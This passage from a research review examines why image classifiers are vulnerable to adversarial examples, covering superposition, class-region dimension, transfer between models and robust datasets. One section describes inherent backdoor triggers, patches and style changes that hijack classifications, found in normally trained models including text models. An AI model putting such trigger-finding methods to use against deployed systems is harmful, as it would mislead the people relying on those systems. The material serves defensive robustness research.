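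Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, also found late gains with a strong set of attacks, including on MNIST at a limit of 0.03. They link the gains to a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. Setting the four largest to zero in a small vision transformer cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 39.84% to 21.88%, while zeroing four random values left it at 38.75%. But zeroing the largest values also lowered clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, so it damaged the network in other ways.

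#### Batch normalisation

Haldar and colleagues found no gain from longer training in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales internal values using the average and spread of each batch of training images. They attribute this to the different boundaries these networks learn. Another explanation, suggested by van den Beemt and colleagues' results, is that batch normalisation keeps a network's scores from growing without limit, so the attack keeps working and reveals the network's true weakness.

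In *Batch Normalization Is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway et al. found that batch normalisation lowered accuracy by double-digit percentages on five datasets, under random noise as well as under attack. Rounding can't account for all of this, because it can't hide a network's weakness to random noise, which doesn't depend on the slope of the loss. When Galloway et al. replaced batch normalisation with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, vulnerability no longer depended on input dimension. This suggests that the design of a network may contribute to the extra vulnerability of larger images. Together, these results are some of the clearest evidence that a particular part of the architecture contributes to vulnerability.

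#### What the data contribute

Slow learning causes vulnerability only if the data vary much more in some directions than in others and the classes overlap in the high-variance directions. For a linear model, rescaling the data before training so that they vary equally in every direction would remove the first condition. This has much the same effect on learning speed as switching to a second-order optimiser. It is therefore somewhat arbitrary whether to call the cause an unevenly spread dataset or an optimiser that handles such datasets badly.

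Better optimisation can't help in directions that carry no information. In the two-point drawing, x₂ is zero for every training example, so training never changes its weight. The earlier theorem by Haldar and colleagues, on the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension, covers a similar case in which the vulnerability remains even after training has converged.

### Features that share too few dimensions

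Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the way networks store features. A layer with m units can store at most m features in perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues studied this overlap, called superposition, in synthetic settings.

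Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and is stored along a direction fᵢ of length 1. When the network reads feature j, it gets

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ) over all other features i.

The second part is interference, which is small on a typical image because only a few features are present. The network can learn to compensate by subtracting a little from each reading, but an attacker can make the interference large by changing many features at once.

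For example, if a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap fᵢ · fⱼ is at least about 0.2 in size. Suppose every overlap with feature j has that size, and an attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.01 in the harmful direction. The reading of feature j then changes by 99 × 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.2. Changing feature j itself by 0.01 would have about a twentieth of that effect. The calculation is much like the one in the linear argument, but it sums over overlapping features instead of pixels.

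#### Toy models

Gorton and Lewis tested this in networks that compress 100 input features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. The networks stored more features when the features were rarer. Gorton and Lewis then attacked each network with changes to its inputs that were 10% as long as an average input. Networks that stored more features per unit were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

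In this experiment, Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features were present in the data, and this was the only source of difference between the networks. They recognise that this makes the comparison less clean, though they expect it to understate the effect. The experiment is good evidence that superposition and vulnerability rise together, but the original cause of both was a property of the data distribution.

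A second experiment kept the data the same and changed the training. Adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per unit than standard ones, and in the example Gorton and Lewis examined, the average interference was about half as large. The adversarially trained networks were also more robust than standard networks with the same amount of superposition, so robustness can't depend only on the number of features per unit. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it also depends on how the features are arranged.

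#### Image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly because nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's internal values from a small number of learned features. A layer with more superposition should be harder to rebuild. They compared a standard ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with three that other researchers had adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, 3 and 5. For the same number of features per image, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' internal values more accurately.

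They also counted how many autoencoder features each image activated. In the last group of layers, clean images activated an average of 126 features. Images altered by a many-step attack activated 351, as the superposition account predicts, but a one-step attack raised the number only to 128.

These results show that adversarial training changes how a network represents images. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly, so the results do not show that reducing it would make a real classifier robust. Adversarial training might also make a network discard fine detail, which would make the remaining values easier to rebuild whether or not superposition had been the weakness.

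*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) gives evidence for this second possibility. Elimadi trained the same kind of toy network on data with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped all 70 weak features and no others at each of the four levels of sparsity tested. At two of these levels, the standard networks kept all 100 features.

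The experiment's design made this result likely. The attack's length was 10% of an average input's, or roughly 1 in these data, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or swamp any weak feature, so the network gained little by storing it. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from a range in which he had already seen adversarially trained networks drop more features. The experiment shows how adversarial training could reduce superposition, but it also suggests that superposition is partly a side effect of relying on fragile features.

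*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that it is still unknown whether reducing the overlap between features in a network of fixed size would make it more robust without making it worse at its task. In the strongest control experiment so far, Stevinson and colleagues made the network wide enough for every feature to have its own direction, which also gave it more capacity. Studies of adversarial training use different measures of the number of features and find different trends.

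Superposition depends on the network's width as well as on the data, so this explanation gives architecture a larger role than the slow-learning explanation does. If superposition is the main cause, removing it will unavoidably make small networks less capable, because superposition allows a small network to do the work of a much larger one.

### Class regions that fill the image space

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network is vulnerable because the region it confidently labels "cat" extends through nearly all of image space, so any picture of a dog is close to some point in that region. They call this exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

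To map a class region, they start with an image of random static and change it step by step to raise the network's confidence in the class. They stop when confidence passes 90% and repeat the search from new static, up to a million times. They then estimate how many dimensions the resulting images occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the images along their D principal components. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

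The table compares the participation ratio of photographs of one class with that of the network's region for a class. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and its "class" here is a short description such as "a photo of a cat".

| Network | Pixel values per image | Photographs | Network's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
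| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 dimensions for the WideResNet's regions and about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs. For CLIP, the region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the region for a real description.

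A simple geometric model, in which the class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, shows why dimension could matter. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random point, so a region with few dimensions is about 22 units away in CIFAR-10's space. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions and roughly the volume of a standard network's region, the distance falls to about 7, which is still about four times the ℓ2 distance of 1.7 that the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit allows. The model gives the direction of the effect but does not account for how small real perturbations are.

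#### Dimension and robust accuracy

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that the class regions of more robust networks would have fewer dimensions. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the average participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell from about 3,060 for a network with no robust accuracy to about 250 for the most robust. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. The regions of robust networks were also farther from random static and, for the one class checked, from photographs of other classes.

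In the most robust networks, a few regions contained recognisable pictures. One network with a robust accuracy of 71.07% had participation ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and images from these regions looked like the animals. For most other classes and networks, the images looked like noise. Dimension also did not fall steadily as robustness rose. A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, the latter close to the maximum.

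The size of the gap between networks and people depends on how the researchers measured it. They compare everything a network accepts as a cat with a collection of cat photographs, not with everything a person would accept. A person still sees a cat in a photograph with faint static, and static can vary in all 3,072 dimensions. By a strict definition, the set of images a person accepts therefore also has full dimension, although its volume may be far smaller than the network's.

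The search method probably also raises the estimates for fragile networks. In the least robust networks, the search started from random static and barely had to change it to reach the class region. The final images were therefore still almost entirely static, which varies in every direction regardless of the network. A high participation ratio may mainly show that the region is easy to reach from anywhere, which is close to restating that the network is vulnerable.

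The confidence threshold may exaggerate the trend across networks. Standard networks often give correctly classified test images a confidence of 95% or more, while robust networks give them only 60% to 70%. A threshold of 90% therefore includes most real photographs for a standard network but excludes many for a robust one, which could make the robust network's regions look smaller. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues set an even stricter threshold, a similarity score of 0.6, although real photographs typically score about 0.3 for a short description.

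The main finding, that standard networks give confident labels to vast numbers of meaningless images, does not depend on the exact dimension. Walter et al. (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, similarly report that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where a network is confidently wrong. But the evidence that these large regions cause vulnerability is correlational. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have class regions with fewer dimensions, so it is unclear whether shrinking the regions makes a network robust or robust training shrinks them as a by-product.

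Salvatore and colleagues consider this account more useful than theorems about high-dimensional data because a different training method can change a network's regions, whereas the number of pixels is fixed. The data still matter, because a training set of photographs leaves most of image space unlabelled. More photographs alone do not seem to solve the problem, since CLIP's regions are still enormous even though it learned from a massive dataset. Adding images made by image generators to the training set has improved the results of adversarial training, and Salvatore and colleagues think these images help by bringing the network's regions closer to the real data distribution.

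## What transfer between different models shows about the cause

Many adversarial examples made on one network also fool others. People who blame the dataset treat this transfer as their main evidence, since the networks share training data. If each network's design and training gave it its own weaknesses, transfer would be rare.

The weak point, as in Lindqvist and Izmailov's argument by elimination, is that such networks usually share a task, an objective and an optimiser as well as a dataset. Experimenters seldom separate these influences, because it is convenient to test transfer between ready-made networks all trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Inkawhich (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target …*, calls it a "glaring weakness" of work on transfer attacks that researchers assume the surrogate and the target have exactly the same training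 dataset.

An experimenter can attribute transfer to the dataset only by showing that transfer falls when the surrogate and the target learn from different data and nothing else changes. If transfer falls when the dataset stays the same and the training objective changes, a shared dataset is not enough to make the same adversarial examples fool both models.

Low transfer does not rule out the dataset as the cause, however. In a three-dimensional version of the two-point drawing, class A is at (1, 0, 0) and class B is at (−1, 0, 0). One network classifies a point as A when x₁ + 10x₂ is positive, and another does so when x₁ + 10x₃ is positive. Moving the class A point to (1, −0.2, 0) makes the first network misclassify it but not the second, and moving it to (1, 0, −0.2) does the reverse. Neither example transfers, yet both networks are vulnerable because the data never vary along x₂ or x₃.

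High transfer is also limited evidence, because it concerns only the adversarial examples that transfer. It gives no reason to blame the dataset for examples like Nakkiran's, which fool a single network.

### Triggers in normally trained networks

A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a network give an answer of the attacker's choice whenever an image contains a certain trigger, such as a small coloured patch. Attackers usually plant one by tampering with the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found triggers that work on networks nobody had tampered with. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a VGG16 network from the official PyTorch website assign 93.82% of the ImageNet validation images to one chosen class. A later version of the work, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng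 and colleagues, 2024), found at least one such weakness in each of 54 image and text models.

Unlike an ordinary adversarial perturbation, each of these triggers has to work on most images, and it may be visible as long as people would still name the picture correctly. Tao and colleagues studied the triggers by varying the dataset, the architecture and the learning procedure in turn. All the networks in these experiments learned from CIFAR-10. The triggers were either patches, which replace a limited number of pixels, or style changes, which alter the whole picture.

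To test the role of the dataset, researchers made triggers that worked on three networks at once (VGG13, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet) and tried them on five others. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest was a style change meant to work on images of every class. It still moved about half the test set into the chosen class on three of the networks, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. The researchers also trained three networks on random 80% subsets of the training images. Triggers made on one of these networks worked on the others 80.9% to 96.3% of the time.

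Neither experiment replaces CIFAR-10 with a different dataset. Two random 80% subsets share, on average, 80% of their images, and both follow the same distribution. The dataset view predicts these results, but so does the view that standard training is to blame. The first experiment also favours shared weaknesses, because each trigger had to work on three different architectures before the transfer test began.

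Tao and colleagues made triggers on two networks from the same family, such as two ResNets, and most of the triggers worked better on networks in that family than on others. One exception was a patch that made networks classify images of one class as another. It worked on most architectures regardless of which family was used to make it, and Tao and colleagues attribute it to the dataset.

A trigger made on a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small tiles, succeeded 80.4% of the time on the transformer and 72.4% of the time on a ResNet-50, but triggers made on the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. Networks with different architectures trained on the same dataset can therefore share only some of their weaknesses.

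To test the effect of the learning procedure, Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet18 several times, changing one setting each time, and tried the existing triggers on it. Smaller training batches lowered the success of every trigger by about 20%, though success rates stayed at around 50% or more. Switching to the Adam optimiser noticeably weakened one patch. The length of training, the learning rate and weight decay had little effect. The experiment did not test a different training objective, which is the part of the learning procedure that matters most to the dispute.

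Tao and colleagues conclude in both versions of their work that dataset composition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. When discussing the transfer results, however, they called the dataset "an important root cause" in 2022 and only "an important factor" in 2024. The later, weaker wording fits the evidence better.

Their attempted repair is another reason for caution. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network on images carrying patch triggers, which they regenerated during training. The success rate of new patches made against the network fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.07% to 91.04%. A network can evidently learn from the same photographs and lose most of this weakness. But the retraining did much less against style changes that imitate sunlight, which still succeeded 73.28% of the time, down from 89.87%.

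### Patterns found without attacking a network

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a natural trigger in ImageNet. The appearance of the "tennis ball" class lets an attacker make a network classify an image as "tennis ball" with a small perturbation, without changing the training set. The paper argues that, without strong assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the dataset. A network that responds to such a pattern may therefore have correctly learned a feature of its training data.

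Researchers usually find triggers by searching for whatever fools a particular network, so the triggers may reflect that network's training as well as its data. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) avoided this problem by searching ImageNet itself for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. They used statistical controls to discard chance correlations, then tested the remaining patterns on networks. The patterns shifted the predictions of several architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, and their effects were more targeted than those of generic damage to the image.

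This is better evidence that the dataset is the cause than transfer from a surrogate is, because no surrogate's training can have shaped the patterns. It extends the idea behind Tramèr and colleagues' class-average attack from MNIST to ImageNet. The effects were modest, however. Mandal and colleagues mostly moved the target class up a network's ranking or into its top few answers, and did not consistently make it the first choice. Their result supports the claim that a dataset can create shared sensitivities, but it does not establish that these sensitivities explain ordinary adversarial examples, which do change the first choice.

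### The same dataset with a different objective

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ImageNet classifiers that share the ResNet-50 architecture, one given standard training and the other adversarial training. The researchers used 500 images that every network compared had classified correctly, and limited perturbations to 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the share of images on which a basic many-step attack succeeded.

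| Network on which the examples were made | Standard ResNet-50 fooled | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 32.2% |

Six attacks designed to transfer did little better, with success rates of at most 2.2% from the standard network to the adversarially trained one and 6.4% in the other direction. A direct attack fooled the adversarially trained network on almost a third of the images, so it still had weaknesses, but the standard network mostly did not share them.

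The 0.4% figure should be compared with transfer between standard networks, which is also low at this limit. The same attack on the standard ResNet-50 fooled three standard networks of other architectures on 1.4%, 3.4% and 3.6% of images. The best of the attacks designed to transfer averaged 14.3% at this limit and 71.9% at the larger limit of 16/255, which is common in research on transfer.

Wang and colleagues argue that attacks may succeed at the larger limit partly because they damage the picture, which could mislead networks that share no particular weakness. If they are right, networks trained on the same dataset share fewer weaknesses than the high transfer rates in the literature suggest, and the dataset view has less transfer to explain.

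Adversarially trained networks had more in common with one another. Among four such networks of different architectures, transfer succeeded on 1.4% to 13.6% of images. These rates look low partly because the targets are hard to fool even with a direct attack. They are about 10% to 32% of the success rate of a direct attack on the same target, compared with about 1% for transfer from the standard ResNet-50 to the adversarially trained one.

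Wang and colleagues also mapped the pixels where a small change would most affect each network's loss. The maps of adversarially trained networks resembled one another across architectures. Maps from two standard networks, or from a standard and an adversarially trained network, had almost no similarity.

The same pattern appeared in systems that answer questions about pictures. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and swapped only the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model. All four encoders had the same architecture. Adversarial examples made on the standard CLIP encoder fooled systems with adversarially trained encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Examples made on one adversarially trained encoder fooled systems with a different one 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with about 13% for direct attacks.

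Purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches a classifier, also shared weaknesses. Examples made through one diffusion-based purifier fooled systems with eight other purifiers between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time. All these systems used the same standard ResNet-50 classifier, so the result concerns what different purifiers fail to remove, not what different classifiers have in common. Sharing a classifier did not guarantee transfer, though. Examples made through a simple averaging filter fooled the system with DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, only 7.4% of the time.

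In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) studied the effect of adversarial training on a larger scale. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and obtained standard versions of each. Their transfer tests used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions, with perturbations limited to 16/255. Standard targets are more accurate on clean images, so the last column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

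| Surrogates | Targets | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on transferred examples | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates did more damage than those made with standard surrogates, both to standard targets and to adversarially trained ones. The attacks could change inputs by up to 16/255, eight times the 2/255 limit that Awad and colleagues used in adversarial training, so some of the damage may come from the size of the changes. Size cannot explain the whole difference, because the adversarially trained targets lost only a quarter of their accuracy to changes of the same size from standard surrogates.

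Architecture also mattered. Adversarial examples made on a standard DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of a larger standard DenseNet to 8.45%, while those made on a small standard vision transformer left it at 34.25%. Both surrogates were trained to classify ImageNet.

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on parts of objects. In their illustration, an adversarially trained DenseNet attended to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while a standard one attended to the texture of its feathers and patches of background. This would explain why perturbations transfer better from adversarially trained networks to standard ones than the other way around. Standard networks use an ostrich's shape as well as its texture, so a perturbation that disrupts the shape can fool both kinds of network, while one that disrupts only the texture has little effect on a network that relies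 little on texture.

This explanation is compatible with the view that datasets contain robust and non-robust features. The objective would determine which of these features a network relies on, and therefore which other networks share its weaknesses. But the results rule out the simpler claim that training networks on the same dataset is enough to make them fail on the same inputs.

### Images from different sources

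Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, varied the source of the data and the architecture separately. For each of three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google. They trained 72 networks with three architectures and four levels of class balance. Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, whether or not their images came from the same search engine. Attacks between different architectures had little success.

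This is limited evidence that a shared architecture matters more than a shared dataset. The two datasets probably differed little, because Alecci and colleagues checked both by hand and removed paintings, sketches and poor-quality pictures. They also fine-tuned existing networks. If networks of the same architecture started from the same weights, as they usually do in fine-tuning, that could account for much of their shared weakness.

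The study's separate analysis of data source compares attacks from Bing-trained to Google-trained networks with attacks in the opposite direction. It has no baseline in which both networks were trained on data from the same source, so it does not measure how much transfer is lost when the source changes. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained networks were more successful, but those networks were also less accurate on clean images.

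Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied a similar scheme to five detectors of faked faces. On images from FaceForensics++, the dataset the detectors had trained on, a many-step attack succeeded 99.6% of the time against the surrogate and 89.8% of the time against detectors with other architectures. On images from a second dataset, Celeb-DF-V2, it succeeded 65.1% and 66.7% of the time.

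Serrano and colleagues trained every detector on FaceForensics++ and changed only the images under attack. The direct attack on the surrogate lost about a third of its success, and transfer was no weaker than the direct attack. The drop therefore reflects how attacks work on unfamiliar faces, not a mismatch between the training data of surrogate and target. The second pair of figures doesn't prove that transfer needs a shared dataset.

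The following table sets out what the main experiments held fixed and what they changed.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, standard training | Architecture | Most triggers made on three networks succeeded over 70% of the time on others |
| Tao and colleagues | Data distribution, standard training | Random 80% subset of the images | Triggers succeeded 80.9% to 96.3% of the time |
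| Mandal and colleagues | ImageNet | Architecture | Patterns found by statistics shifted predictions across architectures |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet task, ResNet-50 | Standard or adversarial training | 0.4% transfer in one direction, 5.6% in the other |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet task, adversarial training | Architecture | 1.4% to 13.6% transfer |
| Awad and colleagues | ImageNet task | Training objective and architecture | Adversarially trained surrogates transferred best |
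| Alecci and colleagues | Task | Image source, class balance and architecture | Transfer was much stronger between matching architectures |
| Serrano and colleagues | Training data | Architecture and source of the attacked images | Direct attacks and transfer both weakened on unfamiliar images |

Only Alecci and colleagues trained the surrogate and the target on images from different sources, and those two sources were very similar. A sharper test would be to train networks with the same architecture and objective from scratch on two clearly different datasets for the same task. The comparison would be between transfer across the datasets and transfer between two networks trained separately on the same dataset. If transfer across the datasets were much weaker, that would show that networks share weaknesses because they share data. If it were about as strong, the common task, architecture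 and training would be enough to explain the transfer.

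## Whether changing only the training data can make an ordinary model robust

Most of the transfer experiments kept the dataset fixed and varied the model. The opposite test is to change the dataset and see whether standard training then produces a robust network.

### Retraining on transformed images

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images but left their content recognisable. They then trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on images altered in the same way.

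The argument starts from the Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate classifier possible for a given data distribution. Suppose that T is a reversible transformation, such as a fixed change in brightness, and that h is the Bayes classifier for the original images. A classifier that undoes T and then applies h is as accurate on the transformed images as h is on the originals, so the best possible clean accuracy stays the same. Robustness can change, because T can move images closer to the boundary between classes or further from it, while the limit on how much an attacker can alter each image stays fixed.

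In their example, points are spread evenly over a cube with d dimensions and sides of length 1, and a point's class depends on whether its first coordinate exceeds ½. An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε can push only a share 2ε of the points across the boundary, or about 6% when ε is 8/255. Ding and colleagues then rearrange the points so that the class depends on whether all the coordinates add up to more than d/2. The Bayes classifier is still perfect, but the attacker can now change the sum by dε and fool it on a share of at least

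1 − 1/(4dε²).

For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, that is 92%. The true share is higher, because the sum is typically about 16 away from d/2 and the attacker can shift it by 96.

Pixel values in MNIST are mostly black or white, while those in CIFAR-10 cover the whole range. Ding and colleagues made each dataset more like the other. They smoothed the MNIST digits by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the average wherever it was brighter, which gives the digits a grey fringe. They saturated CIFAR-10 by replacing each pixel value x with

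½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Setting p to 2 leaves the image unchanged. A higher p pushes pixel values towards 0 and 1, so that 0.6 becomes 0.83 when p is 8. When p is infinite, every value becomes 0 or 1. The table gives robust accuracy for ℓ∞ perturbation limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Images | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
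|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 3 × 3 pixels | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
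| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, p infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between p = 1 and p = 16, the clean accuracy of standard networks varied by about two percentage points, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 33.0% to 79.4%. Robust accuracy can rise even when a task becomes harder to learn. When Ding and colleagues reduced the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST to outlines, clean accuracy after standard training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

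These results show that the data strongly affect how robust adversarial training can make a network. But they leave open whether standard training would produce a robust network on any of these datasets, because all the robust accuracies come from adversarially trained networks.

The gain on saturated images is also of limited importance because it has a simple explanation. If every pixel value is 0 or 1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than ½ by rounding its input. This protects only against an attacker who alters the image after saturation. An attacker who can alter the original photograph needs to add only 0.02 to a grey value of 0.49 for saturation to turn it white.

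Ding and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first is that saturated pixels lie at the edge of the allowed range, which gives the attacker less room to change them. But letting the attacker go outside that range lowered robust accuracy on fully saturated CIFAR-10 only from 79.7% to 79.4%. The second is that saturation moves the classes further apart. They rescaled the original and the black-and-white MNIST images until the average distance between classes matched that of the digits smoothed over 3 × 3 pixels. Robust accuracy still differed, at 91.3% for the smoothed digits, 94.6% for the originals and 98.6% for the black-and-white images. Rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two values in the rescaled black-and-white images can account for the 98.6%, because those values are still 0.82 apart and the attacker can change each pixel by only 0.3.

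The attacks took only 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so stronger attacks might lower some of these figures. The result for black-and-white MNIST is more certain, because Ding and colleagues trained a network on it with a method that mathematically guarantees an error rate under attack of at most 3.00%. On the original MNIST images, the same method could only guarantee an error rate of at most 37.70%.

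### A dataset rebuilt from a robust network

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* tests the claim about standard training directly. Ilyas and colleagues set out to build a version of CIFAR-10 from which a network could learn only robust features. They first trained a network adversarially and took the values in its last layer before the output, g(x), as a description of each image x. For each training image, they then picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to minimise

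‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂,

where x′ is the adjusted image. They gave x′ the label of x. The robust network responds to the two images in nearly the same way, so x′ should contain the features that this network uses. Anything the network ignores comes mainly from the random starting image and should not help to predict the label.

They then trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the standard way and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives robust accuracy for two ℓ2 limits.

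| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original dataset | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust dataset started from random noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, dataset rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original dataset | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

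The rise from 4.49% to 48.20% is the best-known evidence that changing only the data can make an ordinary network more robust. However, adversarial training on the original dataset did much better, so a network can also become robust when trained on the original photographs. Networks trained on such modified datasets also still appear to use non-robust features, judging by the comparison-network score.

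Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. At a limit of 0.25, a network trained on the robust dataset scored 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, compared with about 48% on ordinary ones.

### Stronger attacks on the robust dataset

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained four smaller networks on the published robust dataset and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One of the four uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The limits of 0.25 and 0.5 in the table are rounded from 64/255 and 128/255.

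| Network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary many-step attack, limit 0.5 | AutoAttack, limit 0.5 | AutoAttack, limit 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 65.25% | 63.73% | 0.47% | 10.42% |
| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 0.62% | 8.11% |
| VGG11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 6.94% | 26.33% |
| ResNet20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 0.19% | 7.21% |

Most of the apparent robustness existed only because the ordinary attack had stopped working, as it did on van den Beemt and colleagues' long-trained networks. The networks were extremely confident about nearly every test image, so the training loss had almost no slope for the attack to follow. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the small convolutional network kept 60.02% accuracy against the one part of AutoAttack that uses the training loss, but at most 0.07% against each of the other three.

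Tsilivis and colleagues' training procedure may have made the problem worse. They trained these networks for up to 2,000 passes through the data, and training that long tends to increase confidence. They also chose the learning rate that gave the highest robust accuracy, and choosing networks by their score against an ordinary attack favours those on which the attack fails.

The original evaluation was less exposed to this problem. Ilyas and colleagues ran the ordinary attack for up to 2,500 steps. They also used a second loss, based on the difference between class scores, whose slope does not vanish when a network is confident. Accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points across these attacks.

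*Towards Robust Dataset Learning* also found that some of the gain is real. Wu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with standard training on the published robust dataset, then tested it using AutoAttack with ℓ∞ limits. Robust accuracy was 36.36% at 2/255 and 14.56% at 4/255, compared with 6.28% and 0.02% for the original dataset. The four networks in the other re-test scored between 0.05% and 4.65% at 4/255.

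The robust dataset can therefore give an ordinary network some protection against very small perturbations, but the amount depends heavily on the network and how long it trains. Neither re-test repeated the original ResNet-50 experiment, so the figures of 48.20% and 21.85% still come only from the first evaluation.

### Datasets optimised against simulated attacks

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried to find a robust dataset by optimisation, without a robust network to copy from. The difficulty is to predict how a change to one training image will affect the finished classifier. They used kernel regression, for which a formula gives the trained classifier directly:

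f(x) = K(x, X)ᵀ K(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

X stands for the training images, Y for their labels, and K for a measure of similarity between images. The method used a K that describes how extremely wide neural networks learn. In each round, it attacked a batch of original images, calculated how every training pixel affected the error on the attacked images, and adjusted the training images and labels to reduce that error.

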